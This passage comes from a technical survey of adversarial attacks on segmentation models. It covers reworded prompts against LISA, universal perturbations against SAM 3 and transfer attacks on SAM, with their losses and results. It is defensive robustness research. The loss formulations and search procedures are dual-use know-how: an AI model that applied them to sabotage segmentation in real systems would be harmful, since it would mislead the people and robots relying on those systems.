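All the attacks on phrases in these experiments used the weights of the model under test. Chen and colleagues don't report testing whether a perturbation computed on one referring-expression model works on another, and they leave black-box transfer to future work. The 84% success rate against EVF-SAM therefore applies to new phrases on a model whose weights the attacker has.

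### Changing the words instead

An attacker can also leave the image unchanged and reword the request. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LISA and two related models, LISA++ and GSVA, with requests including "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" The short noun phrases that SAM 3 accepts offer much less room for rewording.

In most applications, the person who writes the request wants a good mask, so hostile paraphrasing is a less obvious threat than a hostile image. It could arise when a robot or another program forwards someone else's request. The experiments are perhaps more useful as a test of reliability, since an honest user might choose a wording that the model handles badly.

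Zinkovich and colleagues require an adversarial paraphrase to be grammatical, keep the original meaning and lower the mask's IoU. They search for one using SONAR, a text autoencoder that encodes a sentence as a vector and decodes the vector back into a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors, so the attacker can look for paraphrases near the original prompt's vector.

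SPARTA works as follows:

1. Encode the original request as a vector z₀ and centre a Gaussian distribution on it.
2. Draw 32 vectors from the distribution and decode each into a sentence.
3. Run the victim model on the image with each sentence and compute the IoU between its mask and the annotated one.
4. Shift the distribution towards the vectors whose sentences gave the lowest IoU.
5. Decode the centre of the new distribution and save the result as a candidate paraphrase.

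The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 a hundred times. The reward for a sentence is the negative of its mask's IoU, so a sentence whose mask has an IoU of 30% earns a higher reward (−0.3) than one whose mask has an IoU of 70% (−0.7).

To update the distribution, Zinkovich and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change. Leaving out a term that trains the estimate of the expected reward, they minimise:

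−λ₁ · averageᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.2) · Aᵢ ) + λ₂ · ‖μ − z₀‖²

Aᵢ measures how much better sentence i performed than expected. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of drawing that sentence's vector from the updated distribution, divided by its probability under the old one. When a sentence does better than expected, the attacker gains by making its vector more likely, but only until the ratio reaches 1.2. The last term keeps the centre μ close to the original vector and so, ideally, to the original meaning.

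SPARTA is a black-box attack, but it needs about 3,200 queries for each image and request, as well as an annotated mask. An attacker without one could probably use the model's original mask instead.

### SPARTA compared with simpler paraphrases

Zinkovich and colleagues used 300 samples each from ReasonSeg, a common test set for this kind of model, and LLM-Seg40K, whose requests average 15 words. They compared SPARTA with three other attacks:

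- Plain paraphrasing asks the language model Qwen3-32B to reword the request once, without mentioning an attack.
- PAIR, a method originally for bypassing the safety training of language models, has Qwen3-32B revise the request ten times, with the latest IoU as feedback.
- GBDA uses the victim's gradients to replace tokens (words or parts of words), but can't add or remove any.

Plain paraphrasing produces one candidate per request, while the other attacks can produce several. An automatic filter removes candidates it classifies as invalid paraphrases, and the evaluation keeps the remaining one that lowers the IoU most. The table shows how often this paraphrase caused a relative IoU loss of at least 10%.

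| Dataset | Model | GBDA | Plain | PAIR | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg | LISA-7B | 12.6% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 40.8% |
| ReasonSeg | LISA-13B | 4.9% | 17.0% | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| ReasonSeg | LISA++ 7B | 5.4% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| ReasonSeg | GSVA-13B | 14.4% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 37.0% |
| LLM-Seg40K | LISA-7B | 8.4% | 25.1% | 22.5% | 42.4% |
| LLM-Seg40K | LISA-13B | 4.5% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
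| LLM-Seg40K | LISA++ 7B | 1.7% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 23.9% |
| LLM-Seg40K | GSVA-13B | 4.6% | 23.1% | 29.5% | 44.5% |

SPARTA has the highest rate in every row except LISA++ on ReasonSeg, where PAIR does better. GBDA has the lowest rate throughout, even though it is the only attack that uses the model's weights. This may be because GBDA can only replace tokens, which makes it harder to find a grammatical paraphrase with the same meaning.

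A relative loss of 10% is small. It could be a fall in IoU from 80% to 72%, which many users would not notice, or from 20% to 18%, where the original mask was already poor. Zinkovich and colleagues therefore also report mSR, the average success rate over all possible thresholds for the loss. If the thresholds run from 0% to 100%, mSR equals the average relative loss, with every failed attack counted as zero loss.

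For LISA-7B on ReasonSeg, mSR was 25.8% with SPARTA, 14.6% with PAIR and 11.2% with plain paraphrasing. SPARTA therefore reduced the model's IoU by about a quarter on average. Across all the models, SPARTA's mSR ranged from 14.0% to 27.9%. PAIR had a higher mSR than SPARTA for two models on ReasonSeg, LISA++ (21.1% against 15.4%) and a version of LISA-7B trained to explain its answers (14.6% against 14.0%).

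### Better search or more attempts?

The attacks get different numbers of attempts. SPARTA saves up to 100 candidates after thousands of queries, PAIR produces 10, and plain paraphrasing produces one. Zinkovich and colleagues write that ten rounds of PAIR match SPARTA's number of iterations, but they list 100 iterations for SPARTA in their settings.

With a single plain paraphrase of the prompt, LISA-7B already loses at least 10% of its IoU in 24.9% of the ReasonSeg cases. If a second paraphrase had the same, independent chance of causing such a loss, at least one of the two would succeed in 1 − 0.751² = 44% of cases, slightly more than SPARTA's 40.8%. The true rate would be lower because paraphrases of one request are not independent, since some requests are easier to disrupt than others. A fair test of SPARTA's search would still compare it with the best of a hundred plain paraphrases.

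A combined attack provides further evidence that the number of attempts matters. For each request, Zinkovich and colleagues took the most damaging valid paraphrase from all the attacks. On LISA-7B with ReasonSeg, this raised the share of requests with a 10% loss from 40.8% with SPARTA alone to 68.7%. The other methods therefore found damaging paraphrases for many requests where SPARTA had failed.

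The evaluation also discards any wording that doesn't lower the IoU, although a plain paraphrase can raise it. The 24.9% is therefore evidence that the mask depends noticeably on the wording, not that paraphrasing makes LISA-7B less accurate on average. That dependence is a reason to try combining the masks from several paraphrases as a defence.

Under the combined attack, LISA-13B was more robust than LISA-7B on both datasets. It lost at least 10% on 57.5% of requests in ReasonSeg and 53.1% in LLM-Seg40K. LISA++ had the lowest rate on LLM-Seg40K, at 40.0%, and GSVA had the highest, at 62.4%, but no model was best on both datasets. Zinkovich and colleagues link GSVA's high rate to its poor accuracy without an attack. When they ran the released version on ReasonSeg, its average IoU was 44.8%, compared with the 50.5% its developers had reported.

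### Does the new sentence still mean the same?

If a paraphrase changes the prompt's meaning, a different mask is little evidence of a flaw in the model. One of PAIR's attempts replaces "the sauce" with a description of something "distributed throughout the plate in a somewhat fluid form". A person might take this to mean the sauce, the oil or the dressing, so a wrong mask would be understandable. Zinkovich and colleagues found that language models often accept such ambiguous descriptions as valid paraphrases.

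Their filter therefore accepts a paraphrase only if Qwen3-32B gives it the highest score on a five-point scale, its capitalisation and final punctuation match the original's, and the two sentences' embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.825 or more. They checked the filter against their own judgements of 310 sentence pairs. It accepted 84.7% of the valid paraphrases (recall), but only 67.1% of the paraphrases it accepted were valid (precision).

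About a third of the accepted paraphrases in this sample were therefore invalid. If the same share of SPARTA's successes on LISA-7B with ReasonSeg were invalid, its success rate would fall from 40.8% to about 27%. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed several attacks and deliberately included many long paraphrases. Zinkovich and colleagues also used these pairs to choose the filter's settings, so its precision on new sentences could be lower.

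The filter's errors probably favour attacks with many candidate sentences. An attack with a hundred candidates is more likely to have an invalid one accepted than an attack with a single paraphrase. The evaluation then selects the accepted sentence with the largest loss, and a sentence whose meaning has changed is more likely to give a low IoU.

Another version of the filter, which used the language model LLaMA-3.1-Nemotron-70B, had higher precision (79.8%) but accepted only 60.4% of the valid paraphrases. Zinkovich and colleagues chose the version with the best balance between precision and recall. The stricter version would have given a more cautious estimate of the attack's success, because an invalid paraphrase that passes the filter can count as a failure of the segmentation model.

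## How is SAM 3's concept segmentation attacked?

Given a phrase such as "striped cat", SAM 3 must determine whether the image contains any striped cats before it returns masks of them. This gives attackers a new way to remove a mask. They can lower the model's confidence that the mask matches the phrase without changing the mask's outline.

Two universal perturbations from 2026 target this judgement. Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) cuts SAM 3's average mask AP by about two-thirds at a budget of 8/255. AdvPCS removes nearly every mask at 10/255 when the user types a phrase, but much less of the mask when the user draws a box on a video.

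### How SAM 3 scores a candidate

SAM 3's detector proposes 200 candidates and scores each on the assumption that the concept is somewhere in the image. It then multiplies each score by the presence score:

final score of candidate i = P(i matches the phrase, given that the concept is present) × P(the concept is present)

When Carion and colleagues evaluate the model, they keep only candidates with a final score above 0.5. The table shows four hypothetical cases.

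| Candidate's own score | Presence score | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Kept |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Dropped |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Dropped |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | Dropped |

In the second case, the mask may fit the object perfectly, but the user never sees it. In the last case, lowering both scores by only 0.2 is also enough to hide the mask.

The presence score looks like the better target because all candidates share it. If a photograph contains twelve sheep, lowering the presence score for "sheep" to 0.5 removes all twelve masks, since no candidate's own score can exceed 1. To get the same result through the candidates' own scores, an attacker would have to lower all twelve.

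Carion and colleagues separated recognising a concept from locating it because recognition often requires context from the whole image, while finding an object's position is a local task. In short training runs, adding the presence token raised IL_MCC, which measures how well the model recognises whether a concept is present, from 0.77 to 0.82. The quality of the masks for present concepts, measured by pmF1, fell slightly, from 65.4% to 63.4%.

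An attack on the presence score alone would have no effect when the score is fixed at 1. SAM 3 sets it to 1 when a user clicks on one object in a single image or draws a box around it, because the user has already indicated that the object is there. An application can do the same for phrases, for example when it counts sheep in pictures known to contain sheep.

### Universal Concept Disruption

Wang and colleagues published UCD in August 2026. They compute one pattern from 100 images, with at most four phrases per image, and each phrase names something in its image. The loss has four parts:

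- Score suppression lowers the candidates' final scores, so that SAM 3 drops them.
- Mask-area collapse shrinks the masks that SAM 3 still returns.
- Dice disruption makes those masks overlap less with the masks from the clean image.
- Feature divergence moves the image encoder's features away from those of the clean image, and these features are the same for every phrase.

The second and third parts matter when a candidate survives the first. The Dice coefficient is a measure of overlap similar to IoU. For an attacked mask A and a clean mask B, it is:

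Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the clean mask covers 900 pixels. If the attack shrinks it to 300 of those pixels, the Dice coefficient is 600 / 1,200 = 0.5. If the attack instead moves the mask to another object of 900 pixels, the coefficient is zero but the area is unchanged. An attack that only minimised area would not favour the second outcome, although that outcome is just as useful to someone who wants the wrong mask.

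Feature divergence resembles the encoder attack by Croce and Hein, which also needs no prompt. In UCD, Wang and colleagues combine feature divergence, which attacks the shared features, with an attack on the model's answers to particular phrases.

At 8/255, the pattern lowered mask AP from 59.43% to 18.73%, averaged over five test sets. On the two test sets that include phrases for absent concepts, average cgF1 fell from 50.32 to 20.49. The same pattern also works on SAM 3.1.

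### Why attacking presence alone fails

Wang and colleagues also computed patterns that lower only one kind of score.

| What the attack targets | Average mask AP |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43% |
| Presence score only | 57.34% |
| Candidates' own scores only | 37.45% |
| Full UCD | 18.73% |

Attacking only the presence score lowers SAM 3's performance by just 2 points, while attacking the candidates' own scores lowers it by 22. This is surprising because all candidates share the presence score, so lowering it far enough would remove them all.

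A likely explanation, inferred from the score rule, is that a partly successful attack on presence achieves almost nothing. Suppose two correct candidates have scores of 0.95 and 0.90, a wrong one has 0.60, and the attack lowers the presence score from 0.95 to 0.70. The final scores of the correct candidates fall to about 0.67 and 0.63, so SAM 3 keeps both. The wrong candidate falls from 0.57 to 0.42 and is dropped, so the attack improves the output. Because presence scales all candidates for a phrase by the same factor, the attack also can't change their order within an image. An attack on individual candidates can push a correct one below a wrong one, which lowers AP even if both stay above the threshold.

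The gradients may also be larger for the candidates' own scores than for the presence score. If an attacker lowers the final score s directly, its derivative is s × (1 − presence score) with respect to the presence logit and s × (1 − candidate score) with respect to the candidate's logit. With a presence score of 0.99 and a candidate score of 0.80, the derivative for the candidate's logit is 20 times as large. The attack would therefore mainly lower the candidate's score until the presence score fell further below 1.

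The presence score may still be vulnerable under either explanation. A universal pattern has to lower it on thousands of different images, and an attack with a different loss might do that. The ablation is better evidence about UCD than about an attacker's limits.

Zhou and colleagues give a different argument for targeting the detector's confidence. They ran three older attacks on SAM 3 and found that those that lowered this confidence more also lowered mIoU more. But corrupted features could lower both, so the drop in confidence may not cause the drop in mIoU. Wang and colleagues' ablation is more informative because it changes the target of the attack directly.

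### Which training prompts make UCD stronger

Wang and colleagues always tested with phrases, but they varied the prompts used to compute the pattern. In the shuffled version, the phrases no longer belonged to the images.

| Prompts used to compute the pattern | Average mask AP | Average cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse grid of points | 27.94% | 29.93 |
| Dense grid of points | 26.42% | 29.39 |
| One phrase per image | 46.00% | 39.43 |
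| Two phrases per image | 37.15% | 31.16 |
| Three phrases per image | 24.91% | 29.72 |
| Four phrases, shuffled | 27.71% | 30.21 |
| Four phrases | 18.73% | 20.49 |

The pattern computed with a dense grid of points, without any text, cut SAM 3's AP for phrases by more than half. It was also stronger than the patterns computed with one or two phrases per image. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks computed for clicks barely affected phrases on EVF-SAM. SAM 3's design may account for some of this difference, because all its prompts use features from one image encoder, while EVF-SAM also has a second network that processes the image together with the phrase. The EVF-SAM attacks were also designed for single images, so the two results are not directly comparable.

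Computing the pattern with four phrases per image instead of one lowers AP by another 27 points, probably because a pattern computed with few phrases overfits to them, as attacks on a single click do. The feature-divergence part of the attack doesn't depend on the phrase, so it probably isn't the main cause of the drop in AP. If it were, one phrase should have worked nearly as well as four.

Shuffling the phrases weakens the attack by 9 points, but it remains stronger than the attack that uses two correct phrases per image. Wang and colleagues conclude that both variety and a correct match between image and phrase help. The attacks that use shuffled phrases or either of the two grids of points all leave an AP of 26% to 28%. Varied prompts of almost any kind therefore seem to cause most of the drop in AP, and phrases that describe the image lower it by another 8 or 9 points.

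### The budget, and a single image with a single phrase

UCD's effectiveness depends heavily on its perturbation budget. AP was 56.73% at 4/255, less than 3 points below the clean score, and 5.81% at 16/255. The steep fall in AP between 4/255 and 8/255 may partly reflect tuning, since the score at 8/255 comes from the perturbation that Wang and colleagues selected for their main results.

SAM 3 may still be vulnerable to small perturbations, despite the weak result at 4/255. Sokoloff, Rifat and colleagues describe ordinary PGD attacks, with a separate perturbation for each image, in a student poster, *Evaluating Segment Anything Model 3 Against Adversarial Perturbations*. They used photographs of traffic signs and always gave the prompt "traffic sign". Without an attack, SAM 3 failed to locate 24.9% of 3,000 signs. From the rest, they chose 300 signs, 20 from each of 15 classes, and counted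 an attack as successful if the IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes fell below 50%.

| Perturbation | Success at 2/255 | Success at 8/255 | No detection at all, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 91.3% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| Brightening only | 83.3% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Brightening only, smoothed | 60.3% | 76.7% | 68.7% |

Ten steps of standard PGD at 2/255 hid more than 90% of the traffic signs from SAM 3. The attacker had both the image and the exact phrase, which makes the task much easier than UCD's. SAM 3 usually found no traffic sign anywhere in the image, rather than returning a distorted mask. This is consistent with the score rule, which removes a mask entirely when its score drops too low.

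Sokoloff and colleagues restricted two of the attacks to brightening because they eventually want to project patterns onto real signs, and a projector can only add light. They also smoothed one of these patterns, which made it harder to optimise. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 increased its success rate by 32 to 44 percentage points. All the tests changed image files, so they don't show that a projected pattern would work on a road.

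### AdvPCS: training on the most resistant prompts

AdvPCS, which Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, aims for one pattern that defeats phrases, clicks and boxes. Its first step is to find the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For each object in a training frame, the attacker collects three kinds of candidates:

- A large language model rewrites the phrase into several phrases with a similar meaning.
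- The attacker places one click near the centre of the object, one towards its left and one towards its right.
- The attacker takes the tightest box around the object and enlarges it by 15% and by 30%.

From each of the three kinds of prompt, the attacker keeps the one for which SAM 3 is most confident that the object exists, then updates the pattern to defeat all three prompts. A pattern that defeats the hardest prompt will probably defeat the easier ones. The opponent that Chen and colleagues used on EVF-SAM relied on similar reasoning, but it altered embeddings in ways that might not match any real phrase. AdvPCS instead chooses among a few prompts that a user could give, and the selection takes extra computation.

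### How AdvPCS lowers the scores

Two parts of the loss lower SAM 3's confidence. Let r be the presence logit and z the logits of the individual candidates. For each frame, the attacker minimises:

global part = (r_text − τ)² + (r_click − τ)² + (r_box − τ)²

local part = ‖z_text − τ‖² + ‖z_click − τ‖² + 5 · ‖z_box − τ‖²

The target τ is about −4.6, a probability of 1%. A candidate with a logit of 3 (95%) contributes (3 + 4.6)² ≈ 58 to the local part, while one with a logit of −1 (27%) contributes about 13, so the most confident candidates have the most influence. Unlike the clipped loss in Attack-SAM, this loss also penalizes logits that are already below the target, which does not help the attack.

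Zhou and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 6 for boxes and found little improvement beyond 5.

A third part, the consistency term, is meant to keep the pattern from working mainly against one kind of prompt. It converts the candidates' logits to probabilities and penalises the squared differences between the probabilities for phrases, clicks and boxes. Suppose a candidate's probability has fallen to 1% for the phrase and the click but is still 60% for the box. The consistency term is then about 0.23, and the box's share of the local part is 5 × (0.4 + 4.6)² = 125. A small change in the box logit changes the local part more than 200 times as much as it changes the consistency term.

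The printed loss adds the parts, so the consistency term should have very little effect. In principle, it could even work against the attack, because raising the probability for the phrase would also reduce the difference. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that removing any one part of AdvPCS made the attack significantly weaker. Their code may weight the parts differently from the formula.

### Disturbing how the memory changes

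For video, AdvPCS adds a temporal loss. For each earlier frame, SAM 3's tracker stores a map of memory features and an object pointer, which is a short vector that summarises the tracked object. Zhou and colleagues designed UAP-SAM2, an attack on SAM 2, to make the features of consecutive attacked frames differ. AdvPCS instead runs the tracker on the clean and attacked videos in parallel and compares how the stored memory changes in each.

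Let Δo be the change in the object pointer from one frame to the next and Δm the change in the memory features. The loss for each frame is:

cos(Δo_attacked, Δo_clean) + cos(Δm_attacked, Δm_clean)

Each cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The attacker lowers the sum to try to make the stored description of the object change differently than it would in the clean video. Errors from early frames can then affect later ones.

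This target suits a universal pattern somewhat better than UAP-SAM2's, which requires nearly identical frames to have very different features. AdvPCS only requires the small changes between frames to point in a different direction. However, a cosine doesn't measure the size of those changes. In a video where almost nothing moves, the changes between clean frames are close to zero and their direction may be mostly noise, so altering it would do little harm to tracking.

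### Results for phrases, clicks and boxes

Zhou and colleagues computed AdvPCS patterns using only data from SA-Co, the dataset that accompanies SAM 3. They used 100 videos of 15 frames each for the video attack and 1,500 frames for the image attack, and made 15 passes over the data. The table gives mIoU for SAM 3 at a budget of 10/255. In the video tests, the attacker changes every frame.

| Prompt | Dataset | Images: clean | Images: attacked | Video: clean | Video: attacked |
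|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-Co | 87.5% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Click | YouTube | 74.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 6.3% |
| Click | MOSE | 78.9% | 0.8% | 69.1% | 8.2% |
| Click | DAVIS | 68.2% | 0.3% | 69.7% | 7.9% |
| Box | YouTube | 88.2% | 4.2% | 88.3% | 39.6% |
| Box | MOSE | 86.5% | 8.0% | 75.2% | 25.2% |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.0% | 4.0% | 88.1% | 41.1% |

Phrase prompts are the easiest to defeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because phrases require the model to reason more about meaning. But part of the advantage against phrases could come from the data. The phrase results in the table come from SA-Co, which also supplied the training data, while the click and box results come from other datasets. Universal patterns are often weaker on unfamiliar kinds of images, as DarkSAM was.

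For phrase prompts, AdvPCS also improves little on earlier work, because UAP-SAM2, recomputed for SAM 3, already reduced mIoU to 1.2% on the SA-Co videos. AdvPCS improves the attack mainly for clicks and boxes. Averaged over the three other video datasets, it reduced mIoU to 7.5% for clicks and 35.3% for boxes, compared with 20.0% and 49.2% for UAP-SAM2.

AdvPCS was less effective on EfficientSAM3, a smaller model distilled from the SAM family, than on SAM 3. With phrase prompts on SA-Co images, it lowered EfficientSAM3's mIoU from 75.1% to 11.2%. With box prompts on YouTube images, it lowered mIoU only from 71.0% to 59.4%, while SAM 3 started higher and dropped to 4.2%. Not every model that accepts concept prompts therefore fails as completely as SAM 3.

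Zhou and colleagues report that AdvPCS significantly lowers mIoU for all three kinds of prompt on SA-Co at a budget of 4/255, where UCD had little effect. AdvPCS uses far more training images than UCD, which may be partly why it had a stronger effect, but the two teams also use different metrics and test data.

### Why boxes resist most

The difference between boxes and clicks is small on still images and large on video. On the YouTube data, for instance, AdvPCS leaves 4.2% for boxes and 0.1% for clicks on images, compared with 39.6% for boxes and 6.3% for clicks on video.

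Zhou and colleagues observe that boxes are harder to attack but don't test why. A likely reason is that a box gives the model more information, and a test with several clicks on the same object supports this explanation. The table gives SAM 3's average mIoU on the three video datasets other than SA-Co.

| Prompt | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| Two clicks | 78.9% | 15.7% |
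| Three clicks | 82.5% | 18.5% |
| Four clicks | 83.1% | 20.6% |
| Five clicks | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| One box | 83.9% | 35.3% |

A second click doubles how much of the object SAM 3 still segments under attack, but further clicks help less and less. Even five clicks recover much less of the object than one box, although the two work about equally well on clean video. A box marks where the object ends, which may be more useful than points inside it when the features are unreliable.

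If SAM 3 treats boxes and clicks as prompts for a single object, it sets the presence score to 1 for both on a single frame, so the fixed score can't explain the gap between them. The fixed score may help explain why phrases are easier to defeat than either, since lowering the presence score would then affect only phrases. The global part of the AdvPCS loss, which lowers that score, would therefore do little against boxes and clicks.

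The tracker probably contributes to the larger gap on video. A box is more likely than a click to produce an accurate first mask, and Shen, Liu and Ding found that UAP-SAM2 did far less lasting damage to SAM 3 when the first mask was accurate. The image and video patterns were also optimised separately, so the tracker may not be the only cause.

### What happens in clean frames after an attack

An attacker may be able to change only the beginning of a video. Wang and colleagues tested this case with the UCD pattern, which they had computed from still images alone. They added it to the first 1, 7 or 14 frames of 15-frame clips and measured its effect only on the remaining clean frames. The test covered 50 videos and 200 video-phrase pairs.

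| Attacked frames | Clean frames measured | Mask AP without attack | Mask AP after attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45% | 43.45% | 4.00 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26% | 42.95% | 5.31 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94% | 43.58% | 10.36 |

SAM 3 performs worse on clean frames that follow attacked ones. After one attacked frame, cgF1 on the remaining frames was 4.58 points lower, and after fourteen it was 9.34 points lower. The other metrics show the same pattern.

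The drop grows from 4 to 10 points as the number of attacked frames rises from one to fourteen, but some of this increase may come from measuring sooner after the attack. After one attacked frame, Wang and colleagues average over fourteen frames, and the model has had time to recover by the last of them. After fourteen attacked frames, they measure only the next frame. A fairer comparison would measure the same number of frames after the last attacked one.

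SAM 3 keeps most of its accuracy in all three settings. Gebremedhin and colleagues did much more damage to SAM 2.1, whose tracker failed almost completely when they changed only the first frame. Their attack made a separate pattern for each video, which may explain part of the difference, but SAM 3's handling of phrases probably matters too. A tracker that starts from a click or box on the first frame depends on what it stores from that frame. Given a phrase, SAM 3 runs its detector on every frame, so it can find the object again as soon as a clean frame arrives. It can also use a new detection to correct a tracked mask that has drifted.

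Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to SAM 3's video memory. SAM 3's rules for removing false detections could also contribute, although this is an inference from its design. In the default settings described by Carion and colleagues, SAM 3 removes a new track unless it matches a detection on at least half the frames in a window of about 15. If the detector finds a dog on only one of 14 attacked frames and again on the clean frame that follows, the track matches a detection on two of 15 frames. SAM 3 may then remove the dog's mask from the clean frame, which would prolong the effect of the attack.

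## Do the attacks work when the model's weights are hidden?

Transfer attacks and query attacks, which don't need the victim's weights, work much less well than white-box attacks. Perturbations computed on the smallest version of SAM leave most masks on the larger versions usable, and a query attack on SAM did limited damage even with clearly visible noise. A pattern computed on SAM 3 damages SAM 3.1 as badly as SAM 3, but the two models may share an image encoder, in which case the attacker already had the most important weights.

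### Why a perturbation carries over at all

A transfer attack works to the extent that the victim model's gradient agrees with the surrogate's. Suppose 3.1 million small changes to an image lower a pixel's logit by 10 in total when every change has the right sign. Some of the signs chosen using the surrogate will be wrong for the victim. If all the changes matter equally and a share p of the signs is right, the victim's logit falls by 10 × (2p − 1).

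| Signs that are right for the victim | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 55% | 1 |
| 50% (chance) | About 0 |

A pixel with a logit of +6 leaves the mask only if more than 80% of the signs are right, but an uncertain pixel at +0.5 leaves if 53% are right. In this simplified model, getting only some of the signs right removes the uncertain pixels but leaves the confident part of the object in the mask.

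How well two models' gradients agree should depend on what the models share:

- Another size of the same model has the same basic design and training data, but its own weights.
- A later version may keep some of the old weights or have an entirely new encoder.
- A distilled copy is a smaller network that its developers trained to reproduce the original's outputs.
- A model with an unrelated architecture shares at most some training data.

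The attacks should transfer less well to models further down this list. The exception is a later version that keeps the old encoder, which would be more similar to the surrogate than a model of another size.

### PATA: imitating another picture

PATA, the prompt-agnostic target attack, is the embedding-matching method that Zheng and colleagues use to impose the masks of another picture, the target image. The attacker solves:

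minimise ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x_target)‖², subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ is the image encoder, x the image and r the perturbation. The mIoU measures how well the altered image's mask matches the target image's mask for the same prompt, so a higher score means a stronger attack. With a budget of 8/255, the attack scored 75.7% on SAM-B, the smallest of SAM's three versions and the one whose weights the attacker had. The score fell to 26.4% on the larger SAM-L and 22.8% on SAM-H, the largest.

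Zheng and colleagues suspected that the imitated features were too weak to survive the move to another model. To measure their strength, they added a random photograph, which they call a competition image, to the altered image and encoded the sum. They then compared the features of the mixture with those of each ingredient:

feature dominance = cos(f_altered, f_mix) − cos(f_competition, f_mix)

If the two similarities are 0.7 and 0.5, the dominance is 0.2, which means the altered image influences the mixture more than the photograph does. Before the attack, the dominance should average about zero because neither picture has been altered. The dominance fell as PATA ran for more steps, so the altered image's features had less influence on the mixture even as they came closer to the target's.

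They therefore added a regularisation term that rewards dominance. The first version, PATA+, compares the altered image with several photographs at every step, which multiplies the computation. PATA++ uses only one competition image per step, a random crop of the image being attacked, so the attacker needs no other photographs. The table shows how closely the masks matched those of the target image.

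| Attack computed on SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|
| PATA | 26.4% | 22.8% |
| PATA with momentum | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| PATA with smoothed gradients | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| PATA+ | 29.5% | 25.9% |
| PATA++ | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| PATA++ with smoothed gradients | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Momentum carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. Researchers developed it to improve black-box attacks on classifiers, but here it made transfer worse. Smoothing, which blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels, helped a little. The best combination closed only about 7 points of the 49-point gap between SAM-B and SAM-L.

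The scores also overstate how much of the target mask transfers. When the prompt is a click, the model's mask and the target mask usually both contain the clicked point, so they would often overlap without any attack. Zheng and colleagues don't report that overlap. When they made the regularisation ten times stronger, the attack mostly failed, yet the scores were still 14.2% on SAM-L and 13.3% on SAM-H. The attack may therefore not be responsible for a large part of PATA's 26.4%.

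In the same test, Zheng and colleagues compared regularisation strengths by their scores on SAM-L and SAM-H, the models whose weights are meant to be hidden from the attacker. A real attacker would have to tune the strength on another model, and a bad choice would make the attack weaker than plain PATA.

### Imitating a deformed copy

Transfer is central to Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), Lu and colleagues' method for protecting photographs. It uses a warped copy of the photograph as its target.

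In the first stage, the attacker warps the photograph with a flow field, which assigns every pixel a displacement. A pixel might move 3.5 positions to the right and 2 down, for example. The positions needn't be whole numbers because the method interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which also makes it possible to compute gradients. The attacker adjusts the flow field to minimise the weighted sum of three terms:

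- The deformation term is the structural similarity between the warped image and the original. Lowering it makes the shapes differ more.
- The control term penalises displacements that vary a lot between neighbouring pixels or across the image. It preserves textures and parts of objects.
- The fidelity term measures how far the warped image's features are from those that an attack could reach within the perturbation budget.

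The third term requires a small attack inside the larger one, because a deformation is useless as a target if no perturbation of 8/255 can imitate it. At each of the 40 deformation steps, the attacker runs four attack steps towards the current warped image and compares the resulting features with the target's. Using 40 inner steps instead of four gave only slightly better targets and took much more computation.

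Lu and colleagues found that a single flow field quickly brought the structural similarity to zero, and the deformation then stalled. They therefore optimise several flow fields and use fixed masks to combine patches from each. The final target looks like a collage of shifted and warped pieces of the photograph.

In the second stage, the attacker keeps this target Î fixed and spends 40 steps computing the perturbation r that minimises:

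cos( f(I), f(I + r) ) − cos( f(Î), f(I + r) )

I is the original photograph, and f denotes its features. The first part moves the features away from those of the original, and the second moves them towards those of the deformed copy. In one example, an attack computed on SAM-B changed the mask that a different model, FastSAM, produced for the word "marble". The new mask covered an area that was background in the photograph but contained part of a marble statue in the deformed copy.

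### Results on larger versions of SAM

Lu and colleagues computed each attack on SAM-B with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on 1,000 images with 98,875 annotated masks. They used five random clicks and three box sizes per mask. They measured overlap with the annotations as mIoU, so a lower score here means a stronger attack.

| Attack | What it does | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
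| Attack-SAM, many clicks | Removes masks | 68.1% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| TAP | Moves features away from the original | 63.5% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| ILPD | Refined version of TAP | 63.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| AA | Moves features towards another image | 61.1% | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| PATA | Moves features towards another image | 61.4% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| PATA++ | PATA with regularisation | 61.5% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
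| UAD | Moves features towards a deformed copy | 51.5% | 66.1% | 69.0% |

UAD is the strongest attack on all three models, but SAM-L and SAM-H still have an mIoU of more than 65% under it. The share of masks with an IoU below 50% was 44% on SAM-B, 26% on SAM-L and 23% on SAM-H, and some of those masks would have been poor even without an attack. If a photographer used UAD, someone with a larger SAM would therefore probably still get a usable mask about three times out of four.

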